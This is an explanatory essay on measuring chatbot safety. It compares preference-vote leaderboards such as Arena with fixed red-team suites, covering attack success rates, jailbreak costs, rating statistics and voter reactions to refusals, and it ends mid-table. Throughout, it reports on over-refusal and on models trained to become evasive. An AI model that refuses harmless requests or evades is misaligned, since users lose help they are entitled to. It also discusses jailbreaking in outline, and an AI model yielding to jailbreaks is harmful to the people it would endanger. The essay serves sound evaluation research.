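# Preference-vote leaderboards and fixed red-team suites as measures of chatbot safety

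## What it means to measure the safety of a chatbot

Evaluating a chatbot's safety means estimating how readily it gives harmful help, so that people can compare models and decide which to release, buy or allow. A hospital choosing a chatbot for its staff needs to know how likely a model's protections are to fail, for whom, and after how many tries. A regulator needs the same information. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, suggested in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that governments could make a minimum standard of protection a condition of public procurement.

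Buyers who ask whether a chatbot is safe are commonly given one of two kinds of number. One is the chatbot's rank on a public leaderboard, where people vote for whichever of two answers they like better. The other is its failure rate on a list of hostile prompts written in advance. Neither number quite measures safety, although both measure something real.

### The vocabulary

To illustrate most of the terms, suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot whose one rule is never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel.

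A *guardrail* is anything that stops the chatbot from breaking the rule. The shop could train the model to decline such questions, or put a filter around the model that blocks any answer containing the murderer's name. Some researchers use the word only for the filter. *SoK* (2025), a review of such filters, does this, though it counts an attack as successful only when the attack gets past both the filter and the model's own training. The wider sense suits a buyer better, because the buyer sees only whether the name came out.

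Suppose a bookshop wants its chatbot to avoid spoiling mystery novels. If the chatbot declines to say who committed the crime, that is a *refusal*. If it also declines to say how many pages the book has, that is *over-refusal*, which means declining a harmless request. Both should be measured, because the shop could eliminate spoilers by installing a chatbot that refuses everything.

A *jailbreak* is a technique for getting past a chatbot's guardrails. If a bookshop's chatbot is supposed to withhold spoilers, a customer jailbreaks it by finding a way of asking that makes it reveal one. A technique that works on most of the novels in the shop is a *universal jailbreak*. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Red-teaming* is deliberately testing a chatbot for such failures, as when the shop pays its staff to spend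 an afternoon before opening day trying to get spoilers out of it. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red-teaming, distinguishes it from real attacks because it is a controlled exercise, usually run by the model's own developer.

Suppose the staff make 200 attempts and 30 of them get the chatbot to reveal the name. The *attack success rate* is 15%. The *grader*, which can be a person, a simple program that searches for the name, or another language model, decides which attempts count as successes. This is harder when a reply gives only a heavy hint or the murderer's initials. According to *Against The Achilles' Heel*, definitions of the attack success rate differ mainly over what counts as a success.

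### The target quantity

The buyer needs to know the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, given a population of requests, an attacker's skill, a number of attempts and a deployed configuration. Without all four conditions, this probability is not well defined. Graders also need a definition of "harmful". *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that an attack success rate is only an estimate of an underlying probability, and that two rates are comparable only if their underlying probabilities are.

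A chatbot's measured safety depends on which requests are tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Xander Davies, whose team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by attacking them, described a model that took the team about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow class of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes on other harmful categories. The developer had focused its effort on the biological requests. A single figure for the model would combine these results, and somebody would have to choose how to weight them. A test can also include requests that the provider's policy allows. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that an earlier jailbreak study had classified as forbidden political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy in one case, was borderline in seven and was clearly fine in two. The earlier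 study had reported attack success above 80% in that category and treated it as a safety failure.

A chatbot's measured safety depends just as much on the attacker. FAR.AI's leaderboard reports the cost of searching for a universal jailbreak, which in July 2026 ranged from $58 for Grok 4.5 to an estimated $14,000 or more for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where the search found none. Those figures assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit. FAR.AI reports that, for some models, real expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98–100% of cases in every domain tested. Specifying the attackers' skill makes that result more informative, because more skilled attackers could use the same methods.

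The number of attempts is the test condition that studies most easily overlook. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1%, ten tries give about 10%, a hundred give about 63%, and 392 give 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a paper, re-examined by Chouldechova and colleagues, that credited its own jailbreak with 89% success and a rival method with 31%. The 89% was based on the best of 392 responses per request, while the rival method was allowed only one response. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

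The bookshop example has the same problem. Suppose the shop's 200 attempts were ten tries at each of twenty novels. Thirty successes are 15% of the attempts. But if the shop counts a novel as spoiled once any try works, the rate could be anywhere from 15%, if the successes all fall on three novels, to 100%, if they are spread across all twenty.

The last consideration is the deployed configuration, which means the model together with its filters, standing instructions and settings, as users encounter it. The same model may run behind a developer's filters on a website and without them on a user's own machine. Davies reported much less progress on protections where attackers can access the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because they can then remove the guardrails. Smaller differences in configuration also matter. Chouldechova and colleagues ran two Llama 2 chat models under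 49 sampling settings, which control how random the model's wording is. With one try per request, about 20% of requests succeeded under nearly all of the settings. With 49 tries, the success rate rose as the settings became more random. Randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any given try, but it raised others from practically zero to a small chance, which is enough for an attacker who keeps trying. A tester who allowed only one try would have concluded that the settings hardly matter.

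### The two methods

The best-known voting platform is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one, or for "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. Its designers chose comparisons over marks out of ten because so many different people would struggle to apply one marking scheme consistently. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each chatbot, called a Bradley–Terry rating, and the scores determine the ranking. The ranking is relative, so it could stay the same even if every model became equally worse. It also depends on what visitors type. In the platform's first 240,000 or so votes, up to January 2024, an automated moderation tool flagged 3% of user requests as unsafe.

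The makers of a fixed red-team suite choose adversarial prompts in advance, put them to every model in the same form, and have a grader mark each answer. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, describes a well-known collection from Stanford University that started with five benchmarks and 24 models. One benchmark contains 100 requests that nearly anyone would call harmful. Another mixes 450 safe and unsafe prompts to measure over-refusal as well as compliance with unsafe requests. A third uses multiple-choice questions to test for social bias rather than refusal. The result of a fixed suite is a rate, which, unlike a ranking, is meaningful even for a single model. Anyone with the prompts and the grader can repeat the test. However, the rate describes only the chosen prompts, which the makers selected before they knew how anyone would attack next year's models.

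### Validity, reliability and generalisation

Safety, like intelligence or anxiety, can't be observed directly. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for the extent to which a score reflects the property it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 expert reviewers to assess the construct validity of 445 published language-model benchmarks. They found that 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Some articles didn't define the property at all, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example of a contested property.

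A test is *reliable* if it gives about the same result when repeated. A test that puts the same fifty blunt questions to the bookshop chatbot every Monday will produce nearly the same score each time, so it is reliable. But if customers who want spoilers never ask bluntly, it measures the wrong thing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, therefore treats reliability as necessary but insufficient. Even reliability is often missing. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

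A worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues shows how a perfectly repeatable test can show a safety gap that doesn't exist. Two models each give harmful answers to 50% of requests, and the same grader judges both with 80% accuracy. On the first model's answers, the grader catches 76% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so it reports a harmful-answer rate of 46%. On the second model's, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%. (The catch and false-alarm rates are calculated from the totals.) The second model looks clearly worse even though both give harmful answers equally often, and testing ten thousand more prompts would only measure the false difference more precisely.

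Validity can also fail when the property being measured turns out to be several properties. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether "refuses harmful requests" is a single trait of a model. They used the results of 81 models on HarmBench, the only refusal dataset in HELM Safety that still separated the models well. On the other three, models passed 92–94% of items on average. If one trait lay behind the HarmBench answers, a single hidden score per model should predict fairly well which items that model passes, but it predicted them poorly. Using separate scores for direct requests, requests wrapped in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text cut the prediction error from 0.470 to 0.258, while the best one-score version reached only 0.322. The finding holds for those 81 models and might differ for others. Still, two chatbots with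 the same HarmBench total may refuse different kinds of requests, and a buyer who worries about only one kind learns little from the total.

*Generalisation* is the step from the cases tested to the cases that matter. The four conditions matter here because every test fixes them at particular values and every buyer faces different ones, sometimes very different. For example, people usually send a chatbot more than one message, whether they mean well or harm, but *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed rely on isolated single-turn exchanges, with one message and one answer.

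### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that people prefer a chatbot's answers is about voters' taste, on the requests they bring. It can be true even if nobody has attacked the model. For example, a vote between two lentil soup recipes is good evidence of which recipe the voter prefers, but it provides no evidence about the model's guardrails. A model can collect many such votes.

A fixed suite can support the claim that a chatbot "refuses harmful requests", but only for the requests in the suite. Refusal also differs from safety. A bookshop chatbot that discusses a novel's plot only up to chapter ten can avoid spoilers without refusing anything, while one that refuses every request is safe but useless. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that most jailbreak studies nevertheless treat refusal and safety as the same thing.

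The strongest claim is that determined attackers fail against the model, and it is the one a buyer is most likely to take the other two to mean. Testing it requires adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the model's defences. Stated without qualification, the claim has a bad record. Davies said that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried. The effort required had increased, however. One model fell in ten minutes to an attack that was already public, while another, released six months later, held out for over seven hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the increase at roughly 40-fold. A defensible version of the claim therefore specifies the amount of effort, in hours or dollars for example, and describes the attackers. FAR.AI qualifies its own best results in this way. Claude Fable 5 and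 GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks in its toolkit, which automatically recombines known techniques, and FAR.AI says in its announcement that this is "not a certificate of safety".

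## How blind votes become ratings, and ratings become safety claims

Arena (2026) reports that it has collected more than 82 million preference votes and that over ten million people use its site each month. According to Arena's *How It Works*, users in battle mode choose the answer that "best fits your needs", a criterion that doesn't mention safety. Anyone who wants to conclude that one chatbot is safer than another must either make a further inference from these votes or ask voters a different question.

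### The path of one vote

Suppose a visitor asks how to get mould off a bathroom ceiling. Two unnamed models answer side by side. Model A writes one plain paragraph, and Model B writes a longer answer with headings, bold type and a bulleted list. The visitor can ask the same pair follow-up questions, but few do. Chiang and colleagues counted an average of 1.3 turns per conversation in the platform's first nine months. The visitor votes for B. The site then reveals both names and, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), brings in new models for the next round.

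The vote counts toward the public ranking because the visitor cast it without knowing which models they were comparing. Arena also lets people choose the two models themselves, but its *FAQ* states that those votes don't affect the ranking.

Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from sessions that began as direct chats with one model, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In a tenth of direct chats, Arena turns the conversation into a battle between two randomly chosen models. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena now estimates the size of both biases and removes them from the ratings.

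Arena excludes some votes from the calculation. It drops conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity (under 4% of the total). It keeps only some of the conversations that start from prompts many people send in identical form, which removes about 10%. Since September 2025 it has also removed votes from people who appear to vote arbitrarily. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it gets a public score, and developers may test several unreleased versions privately first.

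### From votes to a rating

Arena turns the remaining votes into a Bradley–Terry rating for each model, using a method that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If model A has the score *a* and model B has the score *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

Arena's software looks for the scores that would make the votes people cast most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to every model's score changes nothing.

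The formula also implies that odds multiply, which held closely in one example from Chiang and colleagues' early data. GPT-4 Turbo beat an older GPT-4 in 68% of 2,564 battles, or odds of about 2.1 to 1. The older GPT-4 beat Mistral 7B, a small open model, in 80% of 197 battles, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the two gives about 8.5 to 1, so GPT-4 Turbo should beat Mistral 7B about 89% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo won 90% of the 144 battles between them.

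Arena publishes the scores after rescaling them to the scale used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A lead of *d* points gives a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 25 | 54% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Differences near the top of the board are often small. LMArena announced its open-source rating software in *Arena-Rank*, which includes a ranking based on votes the company released in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1,124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash came tenth with 1,061. A 63-point lead means Pro would win about 59% of votes against Flash.

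Each score comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for luck in which votes came in. Arena used to calculate these intervals by redrawing the votes at random many times and recalculating the scores each time. Since July 2025 it has used a formula that gives almost the same answer much faster. In the ranking above, Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval ran from 1,118 to 1,131. An earlier preview of the same model came second with 1,098 and had a wider interval, from 1,082 to 1,114.

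Arena now also converts the intervals into a "rank spread", the best and worst places a model could plausibly hold. The best place is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst is one more than the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval. Among the ten models in the July 2025 list, the preview could be anywhere from second to sixth.

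These intervals account only for random sampling error, not for biases that voters share or for how much a score depends on what people ask. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another model as judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations, which correspond to rating leads of nearly 590 points and 23 points. The published rating averages over whatever mix of topics visitors bring.

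### Style control

The visitor with the mouldy ceiling may have chosen Model B for its advice or for its tidy formatting. The vote is the same either way. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a post from August 2024, proposed a way to separate the two. They added style to the formula as if it were an extra competitor with a strength of its own:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *g* × *z*)).

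Here *z* is the difference in style between the two answers, and *g* is the weight that voters give to it. The software estimates *g* and the scores together from the votes. The actual version has four such terms, for length and for the number of headers, bold passages and lists. The difference in length is measured relative to the combined length, because 20 extra words are hardly noticeable in an answer of 500 words but double an answer of 20.

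Length mattered most. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Scale AI, which runs a rival voting leaderboard, also corrects for formatting, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adds a correction for how long an answer takes to load.

The method can't show whether a longer answer won because it was long or because it explained more. Li and his co-authors acknowledge this and suggest randomised trials as a remedy. Somebody also has to decide what counts as style, and that choice matters for safety. The post mentions "common words associated with refusal" as a feature one could add to Arena's original four. The correction would then treat refusing as style and remove its effect from the score, which is the part a reader would need as evidence about guardrails.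 The correction for length may already do a little of this, since refusals are often short.

### Which dangerous requests reach the voters

A rating can reflect a model's guardrails only if visitors make requests that test them and Arena counts the resulting votes. Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) forbids visitors to enter, or try to produce, anything that is unlawful or that promotes violence, self-harm or terrorism. A visitor who asks a chatbot to help plan an attack breaks these rules, even if the purpose is to check whether it would help. The terms allow Arena to screen or remove content but do not oblige it to.

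It is less clear how Arena handles harmful prompts in practice. The platform's designers originally ran requests through OpenAI's moderation tool "to avoid misuse", which is the source of the 3% figure for flagged requests. Their description doesn't specify whether flagged requests still went to the models or whether votes on them still counted. Arena's current policy for listing and sampling models doesn't address harmful prompts. Its changelog records filters as specific as one for image requests sent to text models, but none for dangerous requests.

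Two of the published rules could still affect the evidence. If enough visitors pasted in a jailbreak that had spread online, the filter for repeated prompts would reduce the number of copies, although buyers should be especially worried about popular jailbreaks. Developers may also choose the standing instructions their model receives on Arena, so the configuration visitors vote on may differ from the one a hospital buys.

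### Reading the general rating as a safety score

The simplest way to get a safety claim from Arena is to assume that a model near the top is probably safe. This is a strong assumption, because visitors would have to send enough dangerous requests and then vote for the model that withholds help. Those votes would also have to affect the ratings noticeably despite differences between models in everything else people care about.

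Safety would have only a small effect on ratings even if voters always rewarded it. Suppose that 3% of votes concern dangerous requests, that voters always choose the safer of two models on those, and that they split evenly on the rest. The safer model then wins 51.5% of the votes, which gives it a lead of about 10 points. A score based on 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents is uncertain by about 22 points in either direction. Popular models collect far more votes than that, so Arena could detect a 10-point lead between them, but not its cause. In the July 2025 ranking, the models in fourth to ninth place were all within 13 points of one another, and small differences in coding or tone could easily account for gaps of that size.

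Voters may also reward unsafe answers. Someone who asks for harmful help and gets it has received the answer that best fits their needs, and may well vote for it. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used Arena votes to study how people respond to refusals. Chiang and colleagues wrote that their study concentrated on helpfulness and overlooked safety, and that a parallel mechanism for safety might be necessary.

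Voting has advantages, some of which matter for safety. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older statement of the platform's rules, argued that live prompts from real people are hard to contaminate, whereas a fixed test can leak into developers' training data. The prompts are also varied. When Chiang and colleagues sorted them into 600 topics, the largest made up only 1% of the prompts. The roughly 90,000 voters wrote in more than 100 languages, though the team expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers rather than a cross-section of the public.

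Votes also penalise useless caution. If Model A had refused to answer the question about mould because cleaning products can be dangerous, it would probably, and deservedly, have lost. A test of only harmful requests would never reveal that fault.

To test how well voters judge answers, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students recheck samples of 160 battles, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up facts. The students agreed with the original voters in 73–83% of cases and with each other in 79–90%. The researchers attributed most of the gap between these rates to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Such errors do little harm on most questions, but a voter who doesn't check facts may choose a well-formatted cleaning guide that recommends mixing two products that together give off toxic gas.

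### Asking crowdworkers which answer is less harmful

Asking people about harm is a more direct approach. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in two papers in 2022, and the difference between them shows how much the wording of the question matters.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022), Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to a model and compare two possible answers at each turn. In some conversations the workers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful answer. In others they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and compared the answers for harmfulness. The researchers used these choices to train a second model to predict what people would prefer, then trained the chatbot to give answers that the second model scored highly. The crowd was much smaller than Arena's, with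 Chiang and colleagues listing Anthropic's public dataset as nearly 339,000 conversations from 143 people.

A worker who has to pick the less harmful of two answers has good reason to pick the one that avoids the subject, because a reply like "I can't answer that" contains nothing harmful. The chatbot trained on these choices therefore became evasive on sensitive topics.

*Constitutional AI*, which Bai and colleagues published in December 2022, introduced a method in which a model, instead of human labelers, compares answers for harmlessness by following written principles. The researchers still used crowdworkers to test the finished models, but now told them to prefer the more nuanced, open and thoughtful answer over the more evasive one when both were about equally harmless.

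The chatbot trained to be both helpful and harmless still scored higher on harmlessness than the one trained only to be helpful, but by much less than in the April paper. Its harmlessness score also fell later in training, and the researchers suspected that it was becoming more evasive and that workers were now marking it down for this. They attributed the smaller gap to the new instruction, but they had also hired a different group of workers since the April paper, so the wording may not explain all of it.

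A safety ranking from such comparisons therefore depends on what the workers think harmlessness includes. Under the April instruction, a high score could mean that a model says very little. Under the December instruction, the score reflects both harmlessness and an open manner. Users may well want that openness, but it doesn't make a dangerous request any harder to fulfil.

Even with an ideal instruction, the votes measure only relative harm. If one chatbot gives an attacker nine steps of a ten-step plan and another gives all ten, workers should call the first less harmful every time. The first would then be rated far above the second despite giving the attacker most of the plan. To conclude that a chatbot is safe, a buyer needs to know how often the better answer was still harmful, which the rating doesn't show. The buyer also has to assume that the workers recognise harm and that they attack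 the model roughly as real attackers would.

### Putting the question to the public

*Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) added a question about safety to the Arena format. Visitors to its Safety Arena type a prompt and can click to apply any of twelve ready-made attack techniques to it. They then see answers from two unnamed models and cast separate votes on which is more helpful and which is safer, with the option of a tie.

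Asking about usefulness and safety separately lets a voter say that one answer was useful and the other was safe, which a single preference vote can't express. The attack buttons also partly solve the problem that dangerous requests are rare, because people come to the site to send them. But anyone can use the buttons, so the votes mostly reflect how models handle known techniques from attackers with little skill.

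In one of the paper's illustrations, someone asks for a company's confidential legal documents, and both models politely decline. The recorded votes favored one model for helpfulness and the other for safety. Neither disclosed anything, so the safety vote can only reflect how the refusals were phrased. With enough votes like this, one model could earn a better safety rating than another even if their guardrails held equally often.

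The site also offers an "AI Analysis" next to each question to help visitors decide. This could help a voter who can't tell whether a piece of chemistry is dangerous, but if voters follow the analysis, the rating partly measures the AI's output instead of their own judgment.

The first published Libra-Leaderboard ranking used none of these votes because the arena had just opened and the team hadn't gathered enough data. The safety scores for the 26 models came from fixed tests, drawn from 57 existing and new datasets.

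The overall ranking also included capability. With safety *x* and capability *y* on a scale from 0 to 1, the combined score is

1 − √(((1 − *x*)² + (1 − *y*)²) / 2),

which rewards balance. A model with 0.7 on both gets 0.70. A model with 0.9 for capability and 0.5 for safety gets 0.64, although a plain average would put the two level. A model with 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for capability also gets 0.64, so a buyer who cares about safety has to look at the separate scores.

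### Rating the attackers as well

The ratings described so far leave out the attacker's skill. RedTeam Arena, which launched in 2024, included it in the calculation. LMSYS, the research group that Arena grew out of, described the site's first game, Bad Words, in its announcement, *RedTeam Arena*. The site gives a player a model and a forbidden word, and the player tries to make the model say the word. The result depends only on whether the player succeeds, so nobody votes.

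LMSYS treated each round as a match between the player on one side and the model and the word together on the other. With scores *s* for the player, *m* for the model and *w* for the word,

P(player wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(*m* + *w* − *s*)).

If a player has a score of 1, and the model and the word have 0.5 each, both sides are equally likely to win. A player with a score of 3 would beat the same pair 88% of the time. After every round, the site adjusts the scores slightly towards the result, much as chess federations update a player's rating after a game.

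Scoring the word separately greatly reduces the data needed. With 20 models and 100 words there are 2,000 possible pairs, and rating each pair on its own would take a huge number of games. Adding a model's score to a word's score leaves 120 numbers to estimate for the models and words. More importantly for safety, the method can account for the strength of the players each model faced. Two models that each lose half their games would both have an attack success rate of 50%, but they get different ratings if one faced experts and the other faced beginners.

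The method assumes that a player's skill and a word's difficulty are the same for every model. The first assumption fails if a player knows a trick that works on only one company's models. The announcement also defines a player's win to include rounds the player forfeited. This may be a mistake, but if LMSYS applied the definition literally, models lost rating points whenever a player gave up.

It is harder to infer how readily a model gives dangerous help from how readily it says bad words. Saying a rude word harms nobody, and developers have little reason to train a model to resist a persistent player, so a model might give in here and still protect information about weapons very well. LMSYS didn't make this inference. It wrote that easily persuaded models "are not worse", only more controllable, which could be good or bad depending on the use.

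The announcement reported thousands of players and promised new games and a release of the data after a short delay. The idea doesn't seem to have become part of Arena's regular rankings. Arena now lists leaderboards ranging from text and web search to video editing, but none for red-teaming, and no changelog entry since July 2025 mentions RedTeam Arena. In October 2026, Arena announced an Alignment Index, which according to its *Product Changelog* (2026) tracks how AI agents behave in real-world use, including whether they take unauthorised actions.

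## What voters reward when a request is risky

Arena's public data include thousands of battles in which a chatbot refused a request. In these battles, people mostly voted against the chatbot that refused.

### How often refusals win

Pasch analysed 49,938 Arena battles, each with a single prompt and two answers. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, then trained a small language model to classify the rest. The model classified 88% of a held-back test set correctly. In an *ethical refusal*, the chatbot declines because a request seems harmful, illegal or inappropriate. In a *technical refusal*, it cites a limitation, such as having no access to today's gold price.

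Ethical refusals won 8% of their battles, lost 51% and tied 41%. Many of the ties presumably came from battles in which both models refused. Technical refusals won 16% of their battles, and ordinary answers won 36%. When one model refused on ethical grounds and the other gave an ordinary answer, the refusal won 4% of the time.

Refusals are often short, and the models that refuse most might also be worse in other ways. Pasch therefore adjusted for which models wrote the answers, how long the answers were and how closely they matched the prompt. An ethical refusal still lowered an answer's chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal lowered it by 21.

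Voters were a little more forgiving of refusals when the request was clearly bad. Ethical refusals won 11% of battles on prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, and 7% on the others. On requests for help with illicit activity, they won 15% and lost 34%, so they lost more than twice as often as they won. The results for other categories are less reliable. The published percentages for sexual and violent prompts are identical, although one group has 42 prompts and the other 234, so one row may be a copying error.

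These are correlations, and people who send risky prompts may vote differently from everyone else. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoided much of this problem by using the fact that chatbots choose their words partly at random. The same model may answer one user and refuse another who asks almost the same thing, and Kireyev compared what such users did next in logs of real conversations. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal clearly reduced the share of users who sent another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate was in the opposite direction, which Kireyev attributes to users who kept retrying the refused request. Leaving a conversation isn't the same as voting against an answer, but the result suggests that refusals themselves put many people off.

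### Length and wording

Voters also care how a chatbot refuses. Among ethical refusals in Pasch's data, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a 9-point higher win rate. Refusals that stayed closer to the topic of the prompt also did slightly better. If two models withhold the same information, the one that explains its refusal at greater length will probably get more votes. Style control would remove some of that advantage, but voters would still dislike refusals.

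In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance, where the chatbot gives some of what the user asked for. Partial compliance is fine if the chatbot leaves out the dangerous part. The way the chatbot responded also accounted for about 22% of the variation in participants' judgments of how ethically appropriate each answer was, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%.

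People may prefer a false answer to none. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that participants were more satisfied with answers the chatbot had made up (hallucinations) than with refusals. Adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were infrequent.

Models differ a good deal in how they refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons that chatbots gave for not complying and found that 70% were ethical. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason 92% of the time, whereas GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Ratings of two such models could therefore differ partly because of how they refuse.

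### Model graders are kinder to refusals

Many developers use a language model in place of human voters because it is cheaper. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same Arena battles that users had voted on. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge, 27% with Llama, and 8% with users.

Some of this gap arises because the models rarely declared a tie. Leaving ties out gives a fairer comparison:

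| Share of decided battles won | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical refusals | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusals | 26% | 31% | 27% |

The model graders' judgments are close to users' on ordinary answers and fairly close on technical refusals, but the graders favor ethical refusals much more than users do. Pasch suspects that developers' safety training made the models favor such refusals, though the study didn't test this. The study also doesn't separate refusals of dangerous requests from refusals of harmless ones, so the graders may have been favoring needless caution. Switching from human voters to a model grader would raise the ratings of chatbots that refuse often, even if the chatbots stayed the same.

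### What refusals cost in rating points

Take a chatbot that refuses 5% of prompts and wins 10% of those votes. On everything else it is as good as its rivals, so it wins half the time. Its overall win rate is

0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.48.

A model with a 48% win rate is about 14 points below its rivals (400 × log₁₀(0.52 / 0.48)) on the scale where 400 points mean ten-to-one odds. In the Arena ranking of July 2025, losing 14 points would have dropped the fourth-place model below the ninth-place one.

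The example's 10% is close to Pasch's result of 8 wins to 51 losses, or 14% of decided votes. How ties are counted matters more. If each tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals score about 28%, and the loss falls to between 7 and 8 points. The example also assumes that rivals answer the prompts this chatbot refuses, and if they all refused the same ones, none would lose points.

*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from Arena to model which chatbots people would choose. Proprietary models gave better answers overall but refused more often than open ones, which let weaker open models compete for risky prompts. So a model can do well on the prompts that matter for safety because better models refuse them.

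### What a rare dangerous answer costs

If a chatbot never refuses but gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a thousand, its rating barely falls, even if voters spot the danger every time and always choose the other answer. Against evenly matched rivals, its win rate drops from 50% to 49.95% (0.999 × 0.50), which lowers its rating by about 0.35 points. The leading model's confidence interval in the July 2025 ranking extended at least six points in either direction, so such a small drop would be invisible. Detecting it would take roughly 3.8 million votes on that chatbot alone.

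At a million prompts a day, this chatbot would give a thousand dangerous answers, yet it would score nearly 14 points higher than the chatbot that refuses too much. The leaderboard gives every vote the same weight, so a vote against an answer that recommends a fatal dose of a painkiller counts the same as a vote against one that recommends a dull film.

A developer who cares about the rating also has little reason to fix the fault. If the developer trains the chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, it wins 10% of those votes instead of none, a gain of a tenth of a vote per request. But such training often causes some over-refusal, and the chatbot loses four tenths of a vote each time it refuses a harmless request. Even if voters always punish dangerous answers, the rating falls when the fix causes more than one needless refusal for every four dangerous answers it prevents.

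### Clinicians as voters

Recruiting voters who can recognise harm might avoid these problems. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied the votes of more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries. The clinicians made 26,804 blind comparisons between answers from 13 models on MOOVE, a platform for testing medical chatbots. CHUV, Lausanne's university hospital, says its clinicians wrote more than 3,700 realistic cases for the project.

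The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy, so we can check whether they considered their preferred answers safe. Elhassan and colleagues count a score of −1 or lower as a failure. An answer scored −2 is dangerous or seriously misleading, while one scored −1 has notable problems, such as omitting an important constraint. An 18% failure rate can therefore include answers that wouldn't have injured anyone.

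The prompts in this study were patient cases and questions about diagnosis or treatment, not jailbreak attempts, so the failures are bad advice to people who asked in good faith. The study can show whether expert preference tracks harm, but not how well a guardrail resists an attacker.

The published results cover twelve of the models, listed here from most to least preferred. The preference scores are Bradley–Terry ratings before conversion to the 400-point scale.

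| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Tested on heart-trace images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
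| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
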